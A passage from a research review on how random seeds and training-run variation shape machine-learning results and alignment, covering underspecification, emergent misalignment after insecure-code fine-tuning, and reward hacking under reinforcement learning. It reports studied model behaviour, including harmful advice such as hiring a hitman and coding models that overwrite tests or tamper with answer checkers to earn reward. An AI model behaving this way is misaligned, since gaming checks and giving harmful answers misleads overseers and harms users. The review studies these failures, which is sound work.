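and called the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Take a question on which a model misbehaves with probability r. With squared error, bias² is r² and variance is r(1 − r), so the error is r and the incoherence is 1 − r. A model that misbehaves 19% of the time on that question has an incoherence of 81%, and one that always misbehaves has an incoherence of zero.

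Statisticians traditionally calculate this variance by retraining a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and took at least 30 samples per question, varying the random sampling of answers and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt, so their variance measures noise in the answers. They found that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, while the effect of model size differed between experiments. They take this as some evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

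That conclusion could be right whether or not the seed matters. If the seed determines whether a recipe produces a perfectly aligned model or one that always misbehaves, each bad model has zero incoherence even though the outcome depends on chance. A recipe could also produce the same erratic model with every seed.

### Intervals from a single seed

A study's error bars can be narrow without accounting for chance in the training run. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations. On its scale of susceptibility to emergent misalignment, where 0 means no change and 1 is the worst possible result, Qwen3-8B scored 0.236 and Gemma-3-12B scored 0.220. Their 95% intervals didn't overlap, but those intervals come from resampling the test questions and, as the paper notes, leave out variation between seeds.

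Each score is an average over 13 fine-tuning runs, which reduces the effect of chance. If the score from one run had a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, the average of 13 independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.014, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.020. That is larger than the 0.016 gap between the two models, so new seeds could easily reverse their order.

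*The MultiBERTs* (2021) offers a method for estimating uncertainty, the "Multi-Bootstrap", which requires more than one run. It repeatedly draws random samples, with replacement, of the pretraining seeds, the fine-tuning seeds and the test questions, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the results then reflects the uncertainty from all three sources.

### Claims about a recipe and claims about a method

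Varying only the seed is the right way to study a recipe, but researchers often want to make a broader claim, such as that one method of preference training produces safer models than another. Bethard (2022) argues in *We need to talk about random seeds* that varying only the seed is a poor test of such a claim. A method can be used with many learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, so runs that share the same settings are a small and biased sample of the models it can produce. Ten seeds might all give safe models at one learning rate but unsafe ones at a slightly higher rate.

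Bethard looked at 85 language-processing papers published between 2015 and 2021 and judged that 48 used seeds in a risky way. Half of those relied on a single fixed seed, and the other half compared methods by varying only the seed. Bethard accepts three other uses: measuring how sensitive training is to the seed, combining models from several seeds, and picking the best model from several seeds.

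Jordan's results suggest that picking the best-scoring model would have helped with BERT-large, but with BERT-base it would mostly have selected models that scored well on the test by chance.

For claims about a method, Bethard recommends training many models with different settings and different seeds. If each combination of settings is trained with at least two seeds, this nested design can also separate the effect of the settings from run-to-run variation.

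## How differently do identically trained models generalize?

Two models trained with the same recipe usually score almost the same on questions that resemble the training data. Their scores can differ widely on unfamiliar questions, because the training data often doesn't determine how a model should answer them.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a developer trains a network to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid ones. The network could learn to accept any string with as many opening as closing brackets. Or it could learn a stricter rule that also requires every closing bracket to close an earlier opening one. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". If the rules agree on every training example, a network can get a perfect score with either. But only the first rule accepts ")(", and nothing in the training data favours either answer.

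*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trains networks on 200,000 examples of this task, then tests them on strings where the rules disagree. A network scores 100% if it learned the stricter rule and 0% if it only compares the counts.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data. The problem also occurs outside neural networks, and they illustrate it with a textbook model of an epidemic. Cases initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious, so the first weeks of data can only pin down this difference. The growth rate is 0.25 per day both when β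 = 0.75 and D = 2 and when β = 0.3 and D = 20. But the model predicts that about 6% of the population will be infected at once at the peak in the first case, and 53% in the second. The forecast depends on where the software starts its search for β and D.

In a more familiar kind of failure, the training data favours the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks did predict cancer in the training pictures, so models trained from other seeds would probably have had the same fault. When a training recipe is underspecified, by contrast, a model with the right rule fits the data as well as the others, and training may or may not produce it.

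Underspecification doesn't guarantee that runs with different seeds will generalize differently, though. The training algorithm may favour one rule so strongly that every run learns it, even though the data allows another. Finding out whether the runs differ requires an experiment with many seeds.

### A hundred copies of BERT

The first such experiments used artificial tasks. In 2018, Noah Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks to replace symbols. All of them scored above 99% on familiar inputs, but on one set of unfamiliar inputs their scores ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%.

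McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, asked whether the same thing happens with ordinary language. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added layer that turns BERT's output into a verdict.

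On the ordinary test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. McCoy and colleagues also tested the models on sentence pairs for which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This shortcut often works in the training data, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy varied from 0% to 66.2% across models, far too widely for the choice of test sentences to explain.

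The runs averaged only 19% on these pairs, where guessing would have scored 50%, so most had learned the shortcut to some extent, and even the best run was mediocre. Scores varied much less on most other kinds of sentence. When the first sentence was passive (for example, "The senators were helped by the managers"), no run scored above 4% on pairs where the shortcut fails. This training recipe therefore led to failure on passives almost regardless of the seed, while performance on swapped sentences depended heavily on it.

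McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that the training algorithm is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences determine where a run ends up. As remedies, they propose models with stronger built-in biases toward some rules over others, and training data that covers more kinds of sentence.

### Stress tests in vision, medicine and language

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a wide range of applications. They trained a model several times, checked that the resulting models did equally well on an ordinary test, then gave those models a "stress test" on unfamiliar inputs. For image recognition, they trained ResNet-50, a standard network, with 50 seeds. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained network, BiT, 30 times, with different seeds and three ways of setting the starting weights of its new layer. The table gives the average accuracy in per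 cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |

The spread between ResNet-50 runs was more than 20 times as large on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, but changing the brightness made much less difference. So runs don't always differ much on unfamiliar inputs.

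The medical results are weaker. Ten models that detect eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from their training data than on the ordinary test. Ten models that classify skin conditions seemed to vary more on some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could explain most of this, and D'Amour and colleagues call the skin results exploratory.

Their language experiments are the most relevant to alignment. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models matched human judgements about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But some relied far more than others on stereotypes about occupations, for example by rating "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". Across the models, the correlation between this bias and the actual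 share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a related task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar levels of bias. Repeating only the fine-tuning with new seeds therefore wouldn't show the full range of models that pretraining and fine-tuning together could produce.

Choosing the run with the best ordinary score wouldn't have solved the problem, because that score was only weakly related to most stress-test results. Results on different stress tests were also mostly weakly related, so a model that passed one test could easily fail another.

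### Different valleys of the loss

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that these differences show up in the weights. They measured the loss barriers between pairs of the 100 fine-tuned BERTs from McCoy and colleagues, as Kwok and colleagues later did for their nudged copies. For each pair, they used the largest barrier on any stretch of the straight line between the two models. The models fell into two groups, with low barriers within each group and high barriers between them.

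The 12 models in the smaller group averaged 83.9% on the ordinary test, against 84.4% for the larger group. On the sentence pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails, the smaller group averaged 9.6% and the larger group 30.1%. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the models in the smaller group treat a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words, while those in the larger group have learned some grammar.

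More training doesn't necessarily move a model out of the worse valley. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, some models near the edge of the smaller group drifted towards the larger one as training continued, but those near the smaller group's centre became more firmly settled there.

Fine-tuning does not always sort models into separate valleys. On a third task, 47 of 48 models fell into one group, and the exception generalized better than the rest. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear groups on the original task and generalized better than BERT. BERT's groups also mostly disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained its added layer first and the rest of the network afterwards, so the recipe again affects how much the seed matters.

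In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for where in the network good and bad generalizers differ. They attached the first layers of one fine-tuned BERT to the remaining layers of another and tested the combination on the original task. When the models were joined at an early layer, the combination worked almost as well as an intact model. When they were joined in the last quarter of the network, combining a good generalizer with a bad one lowered accuracy considerably, while combining two of the same kind did not. The test used only ordinary sentences, so it revealed a difference that the intact models' scores on such sentences had not shown. Brown and colleagues already knew which models generalized well, and they didn't try to sort unlabelled ones.

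### When only the order of the data differs

In most of these experiments, both the starting weights of an added layer and the order of the data varied. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in which only the order varied. Image models were fine-tuned to judge whether two objects in a picture are identical, then tested on new kinds of object. A model trained on pairs of random squiggles reached almost 100% on photographs, coloured shapes and handwritten characters with four of its five seeds, but did much worse on all three with the fifth. Another model, trained on handwritten characters, did much worse with two of its five seeds.

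These two setups generalized best, and no other setup showed such a split on all three tests. The experiment shows that data order alone can change how a model generalizes, but five runs per setup give little evidence of how often this happens.

Some runs that look like failures may only be slow. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) describes small models learning a parity rule (whether a count is odd or even). In one setting, three runs of a GPT-style model all learned the rule, but they began to do so at different times, from about step 2,000 to step 20,000. A researcher who stopped training at step 10,000 could have counted a late learner as a failure. In a different type of model, two of three runs learned the rule at around step 100,000, while the third did not reach 90% accuracy and increasingly reproduced its training examples.

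### Hundreds of seeds and two clusters

The most detailed picture of how outcomes are distributed across training runs comes from research into why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. Some researchers think a model can only learn such an ability once it reaches a certain size, while others attribute the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that chance determines whether a given training run produces the ability, and that the probability of success changes gradually with model size.

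The researchers tested this on two tasks that they could run hundreds of times. In the addition task, networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each network size. In the counting task, they learned to write out sequences such as "5, 6, 7, 8, 9", with up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test, and 250 seeds for each size. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with some runs handling the longer problems well, others mostly failing, and few in between.

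This can produce a sudden jump. Suppose, for example, that a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 5%, and larger models succeed more often.

| Model size | Probability of success | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 3 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 73% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model at each of four sizes might see scores of 5%, 5%, 90% and 90% and conclude that the ability requires the third size or larger. With other seeds, the jump could come at the second size, or the score could rise and then fall again. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of variation in real data. On the counting task, scores jumped suddenly with one seed and improved steadily with another.

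In the addition experiments, the share of runs that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually with network size, as did the average score of those runs. However, the smallest networks never succeeded, and a cluster of successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had enough layers or width. This minimum size was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

The counting task shows how an average can mislead. As Zhao and colleagues widened the networks, average accuracy fell over part of the range of widths before it rose again. It fell only because fewer runs succeeded, while the successful runs kept improving throughout.

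Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers took two models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained each whole model further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the smaller model.

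- With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, nearly all the smaller models scored close to 0%.
- With 10%, they split into a cluster near 0% and a cluster at 25% or above, which is the score for guessing among four options.
- With more than 20%, all 80 scored at about the guessing level or better.

The models in the low cluster had failed to learn the format, so they didn't give valid multiple-choice answers. The experiment therefore shows that models differed in whether they relearned how to answer, but it shows much less about what they knew. Randomizing part of a finished model also disturbs it much more than an ordinary change of seed in fine-tuning does. The 1.5-billion-weight model relearned the format every time with 10% MMLU questions, but its runs also split into clusters when the share was lower. A later section discusses whether larger models vary less in general.

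### Why the clusters aren't an effect of the scoring

All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate small differences between networks. If a network gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right about 1.5% of the time. With a probability of 0.99 per digit, it succeeds about 67% of the time. Two fairly similar networks could therefore seem to belong to different clusters.

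To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues used the loss on each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct token. They took the highest loss in each answer and averaged it over all the answers. Because this measure changes smoothly with the network's probabilities, the clusters should have merged into one if they had come only from the scoring. On addition, there were still two clusters. On counting, the failed runs were more spread out but still formed a visible bump.

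The clusters also appeared in Qwen's loss on the multiple-choice questions. A statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution for the smaller model with 10% MMLU questions (p < 0.001). But the ordinary training loss of 80 runs formed a single smooth peak, so a developer could not have detected the split from it.

A third experiment suggests why a smooth measure doesn't remove the gap. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and the training questions fitted both rules. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the main-clause rule gives the correct question, which starts with "Does", but the first-auxiliary rule gives one that starts with "Doesn't".

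A model that has learned the first-verb rule might give "Does" a probability of 1%, for a loss of about 4.6, while a model with the correct rule might give it 99%, for a loss of 0.01. If many models fell between the two rules, we would see intermediate losses, but most runs settle on one rule or the other.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the other sentences in the training data, which the models only had to copy. Models were more likely to learn the correct rule when more of these sentences had a clause in the middle, like the one about the unicorn that doesn't sing. But even when all of them did, some of the 80 runs learned the wrong rule.

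With 90% of such sentences, models with three layers scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. Models with six layers were more systematic, so most scored 100%, but some unlucky ones scored 0%.

### What carries over to alignment

These experiments test abilities and rules, and nearly all the test questions have a known right answer. Learning the wrong rule for forming English questions is very different from acquiring a harmful goal. The models are also small or old, and they learned from much narrower data than developers use to post-train a current chatbot. The results on stereotypes are closer to conduct, but they concern a statistical bias in BERT.

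In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that underspecification matters for alignment because most alignment methods work by changing what a model learns from, and several quite different models may fit the same data equally well. They conclude that standard tests can't provide enough assurance for widely used general systems.

For example, suppose a developer rewards answers that human raters judge to be correct. A model could learn to report what is true, or to report what raters will believe. Both rules give the same answers when the raters are right, so high scores in those cases don't show which one the model has learned. The rule a model learns may or may not depend on the seed. Every run might learn the first rule, all might learn the second, or the runs might split. The BERT experiments found both uniform and varied results, with nearly every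 run failing on passives and scores differing widely on swapped sentences.

If several runs agree closely on a safety test that resembles the training data, that is weak evidence that they would behave alike in other situations.

Researchers found the problem with swapped sentences because they had guessed the shortcut in advance. Comparing several runs can reveal some problems without such a guess. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of ResNet-50 models disagreed on 16% of ordinary pictures and on 51% of pictures of objects in unusual settings. Even when nobody knows the right answer, a high rate of disagreement indicates that the training recipe doesn't determine how the model will respond. But comparing runs can't detect a mistake that every run makes.

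## How much do misalignment rates vary between fine-tuning runs?

Most evidence on how much harmful behaviour varies between runs comes from fine-tuning. Much of it concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer in the training data contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. When a user complained about their husband, one answer suggested hiring a hitman. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from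 the original GPT-4o. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned, about 50% were misaligned.

Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect. Fine-tuning on insecure code didn't have it either, on the same questions, when the user had explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, not just their content. Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports.

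### Twelve models, two seeds

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Joel Schreiber and Ariel Goldstein tested how reliably this happens. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on insecure code. They also fine-tuned each model on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less aligned. They used two seeds for both kinds of fine-tuning, though one model has a result for only one seed.

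Each fine-tuned model then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model scored every completion for alignment from 0 to 10. The alignment gap is the average score of the secure-code model minus that of the insecure-code model, so a positive gap means that insecure code did extra harm. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a positive gap as emergent misalignment if its p-value was below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two models were equally aligned.)

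| Model | Gap with first seed | Gap with second seed | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) | One seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | One seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) | One seed |
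| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | Neither |

Five more models had no significant gap with either seed, and the twelfth, Llama-3.1-8B, had none with the one seed available. So two models were misaligned with both seeds, three with only one, and six with neither.

A researcher who fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B with only the first seed would have reported no significant effect. With the second seed, the gap was twice as large and the effect was clear. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap was almost 50% larger with the second seed than with the first, but either seed alone would have led to the same conclusion.

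The two models that were misaligned with both seeds are among the largest. Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, the gap tended to be larger in models with more weights (r = 0.67), but Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two largest effects may account for this correlation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relationship with size among eight models of up to 70 billion weights.

### Did the two seeds really differ?

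When a model's misalignment is "significant on one seed only", its two runs may still have had similar results that fell on either side of the cut-off. Llama-3.1-70B missed the cut-off on its first seed by 0.001. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a larger gap on its first seed than Qwen3-235B had on either, but it didn't count as misaligned because its estimate was much less precise.

The p-values allow a rough check of whether the two Llama-3.1-70B runs differed by more than noise.

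1. A gap of 0.99 with p = 0.051 is about 1.95 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.51.
2. If the second gap has the same standard error, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of √(0.51² + 0.51²) ≈ 0.72.
3. The difference is 2.06 − 0.99 = 1.07, or about 1.5 standard errors. Noise alone would produce a difference at least this large about 14% of the time.

So the two runs may have been equally misaligned. The evidence of a difference is even weaker for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, at 0.7 standard errors. It is strongest for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model in the "neither" group. That model came out slightly worse after insecure code with one seed and slightly better with the other, and the two gaps are about 2.8 standard errors apart. Noise would produce such a difference about 0.5% of the time in a single comparison, but the chance of at least one such result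 among eleven models is about 5%.

This calculation is crude because it treats all completions as independent. Every model completed the same sentences, so comparing the runs sentence by sentence might detect smaller differences. Each gap also depends on two fine-tuned models, one trained on secure code and one on insecure code, and a new seed can change both.

### When misalignment appears

The seed can also affect how early in training a model becomes misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during its 40 or so training steps and looked for the last "safe" copy, meaning one with no significant gap. For Qwen3-235B, it came at step 24 with the first seed and at step 12 with the second. The two runs ended with nearly the same gap, so testing only the finished models would have missed this difference.

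This affects early stopping, in which a developer ends training before the model becomes misaligned. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the last safe copy had already learned at least 90% of the insecure-coding task. But the right step to stop at can differ between runs, so a developer needs to test saved copies from the run they intend to release. If they had chosen step 24 after the first Qwen3-235B run and then trained with the second seed, they would have stopped 12 steps too late. The last safe copy from that second run had also learned only 75% of the task, compared with 97% in the first.

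The results for truthfulness vary more. Schreiber and Goldstein also gave the models TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Nine models became significantly less truthful with at least one seed, five of them with only one seed. With its first seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned the whole coding task by step 20 and was still as truthful as its secure-code counterpart. With its second seed, it began to lose truthfulness at about step 3, when it had learned only 6% of the task. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast with the seeds reversed, losing truthfulness with its first seed before it had learned any of the task. For these two models, the seed therefore determined whether stopping training early could produce a model that had learned the task and was still truthful.

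"Safe" here means only that the test didn't detect a gap. With a standard error of about 0.5, as for Llama-3.1-70B, the test would usually miss a true gap of half a point. Some of the difference in timing between seeds may also be noise, because chance variation in a single test can change which step is the last safe one.

Early stopping works less well when the harmful task is closer to the behaviour being tested. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned. Eleven had their last safe copy within the first four steps, and the twelfth had none. On average, those eleven copies had only 39% of their model's total improvement in training loss, and none had reached 90%.

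Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a simple fix even for insecure code. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with five seeds and tested it every ten steps. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, according to the paper's supplement. The insecure-code and secure-code models began to differ in alignment after about 40 steps, but their skill at the coding task kept improving after that, so stopping at step 40 would have sacrificed some skill. The two studies used different models and measured the task differently, so both conclusions could be right for the models concerned.

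It's also unclear whether early stopping prevents misalignment or only hides it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped models instructions meant to bring out bad behaviour, such as to be evil. With several of these instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the 52–53% for the fully trained model and well above the 21–27% for the secure-code model. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved more like its secure-code version.

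Developers who fine-tune a model through a company's website often can't save copies during training. Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. However, Zhang and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule and found no run that was clearly better aligned at equal loss.

### The direction and the size of an effect

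Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even if the data contains nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models (Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B) on two collections of ordinary questions and answers (Dolly and Alpaca). They used five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset, and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. They gave every copy 440 unsafe requests and measured harmfulness as the share it fulfilled.

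Harmfulness varied most between seeds for Llama on Dolly after four passes, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82, a spread of 9 percentage points. Some of that spread is answer noise, which at 440 requests and a rate near 0.78 gives each score a standard deviation of at most 2 points. Five equally harmful models would therefore typically span less than 5 points. The seed probably made a real difference, although this was the most extreme of many comparisons.

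Harmfulness rose in every run, so these fine-tuning recipes seem to increase it reliably, though the size of the increase depends partly on chance. The training data seems to be the cause. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, again with five seeds, the model was much less harmful than after training on the original answers.

The value of θ, the probability that a recipe fails, depends on how failure is defined. If a run fails whenever it makes the model more harmful than before, all five Llama runs on Dolly failed, and θ may well be 1. (Five failures out of five only show, with 95% confidence, that θ is above 55%, but the other three combinations of model and data also suggest that θ is higher than that.) If a run fails only when the model fulfils more than 80% of unsafe requests, at least one of the five runs failed after four passes and at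 least one did not, so θ is probably well away from both 0 and 1.

The direction of the effect is reliable only when the average effect is large compared with the spread between runs. If the effects of different runs follow a bell curve, about 2% of runs go the other way when the average effect is twice the standard deviation, and about 31% do when it is half the standard deviation. The change of sign for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could have happened for this reason, since its average gap was close to zero.

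In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on answers that are appropriate in one setting but not in another. Misalignment rose in all four models in each of the three areas tested, which were gender fairness, privacy and physical safety. For gender fairness, they trained the models on advice about choosing farm animals by sex, then asked about fairness between men and women at work. Across the four models, 0.6% to 3.4% of answers were misaligned before fine-tuning and 29.2% to 51.1% afterwards. Bakman and colleagues give a single rate for each model and area, so the results don't show how much the size of the effect varies between runs.

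### Adapter size and answer length

Settings and details of the data that seem unimportant can also cause differences between runs. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) tested the effect of the size of the adapter, the small set of added weights that most of these experiments train. Cundy suspected that a small adapter has too few weights to learn a new skill such as writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens a malicious character that the model already contains, while a very large adapter could learn the skill directly. If so, misalignment should be worst at intermediate sizes.

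Cundy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with 18 adapter sizes, from rank 2 to rank 512 (a higher rank means more trainable weights), and three seeds for each. On average, misalignment was low for the smallest adapters, peaked at a rank of about 50, and then fell.

With three seeds per rank, a high rate at any single rank could easily be luck. A rise and fall across many neighbouring ranks is better evidence, because ranks 32, 48 and 64 together provide nine runs with nearly the same settings. But only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and two questions accounted for most of the pattern. Cundy also switched to a lower-precision number format for ranks above 192 to save memory, which may have affected those results. Cundy describes the results as quite noisy.

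The choice of which weights to adapt may matter even more. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Qwen3.8-27B barely changed after fine-tuning on any of 13 harmful datasets, possibly because the adapter left an important part of the model's unusual architecture untouched. Repeating the runs with another seed wouldn't have tested this explanation, since every run would have used the same kind of adapter.

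In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a little good data seemed to make a model immune to misalignment, and they traced this result to the length of the training answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned. About 40 examples of safe advice were enough to reverse this, and the model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

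But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with safe answers of similar length, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They used one base model and don't report how many seeds they ran, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, answer length is part of the training recipe and doesn't vary by chance between runs, so repeating the original experiment with new seeds might have produced the same misleading result every time.

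### Differences that a test creates or hides

The scoring method can matter more than the seed. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers with different judges and different rules for answers exactly on the cut-off, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Researchers need to score every run the same way to measure run-to-run variation.

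Tests can also make runs look more alike than they are. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, with at least three seeds per mixture. On the standard questions, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the instructions asked for answers formatted as Python code, which resembles the training data, the rate was 25%. Under the same instructions, it was still 22.3% with just 20% insecure code. A developer who compared several of these models only on the standard questions would have seen consistently good results and could have wrongly concluded that the recipe was safe.

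Two models with the same misalignment rate can still misbehave in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on eight standard questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed substantially on at least one of eight kinds of behaviour, most often deception. The models were trained with different recipes, so the study doesn't show how often this happens between runs that differ only in their random seed.

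### How many seeds researchers use

Single-seed results remain common. Fraser and colleagues say researchers usually run fine-tuning experiments on safety only once because of the cost, and Gupta and colleagues say studies of misalignment routinely report a single configuration. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, from November 2026, also reports single-seed results.

That study also fine-tuned harmless control models with the same seeds as the harmful ones. Matching the seeds doesn't rule out training randomness as the cause of the differences between them, although the study concludes that it does. The training answers differ, so the weights differ from the first step, and Summers and Dinneen found that even a tiny difference can act like a new seed. The controls are still evidence against chance, because they showed almost no misalignment across many models and datasets, which would be very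 unlikely if chance caused the effect.

Dubiński and colleagues found that, for one question, the misalignment rate rose and then fell as they added more insecure code. To check this suspicious result, they used extra seeds at the key mixtures, training six models instead of three, and the peak remained clearly separate from the low point.

None of these experiments trained more than eight models under the same conditions, far fewer than the hundred BERTs that McCoy and colleagues trained. Five seeds can show whether an effect usually occurs and give a rough idea of its spread, but they would probably miss a much more harmful model that appears in one run in 20. Repeating only the fine-tuning also leaves out any variation from pretraining, although Chang and colleagues cite evidence that in BERT models a new fine-tuning seed changes more predictions than a new pretraining seed.

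## How does reinforcement learning turn small accidents into different outcomes?

In the fine-tuning experiments, every run of a recipe used the same training examples. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers become its training data, so an accident early in a run can change the data it learns from later.

The accidents that matter most for alignment lead to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring. Suppose a coding model earns reward whenever its program passes a set of tests. It can earn the same reward by writing a correct program or by overwriting the tests with ones that always pass.

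### How one rewarded answer becomes a habit

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, and GRPO makes those with above-average rewards for that question more probable. The updated model then writes the answers for the next batch, so an exploit that earns a reward once will tend to appear more often in that batch and earn more rewards.

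Supervised fine-tuning has no such loop. If 1% of the examples cheat, the model fits the data best by cheating about 1% of the time. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of training. They fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions to arithmetic puzzles, of which 1.2% cheated, for example by tampering with the code that checks the answer. After fine-tuning, the models hardly ever cheated. Once reinforcement learning began, several learned to cheat within 100 steps, and one ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles. Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat.

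Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, work out the feedback for two answers that both earn full reward. Let π₁ and π₂ be their probabilities, K the number of answers sampled, A the advantage (how far their reward lies above the average, on a standardised scale) and η the learning rate. In a simplified model, each step changes the ratio of the two probabilities by

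expected change in log(π₁/π₂) = η × A × K × (π₁ − π₂)

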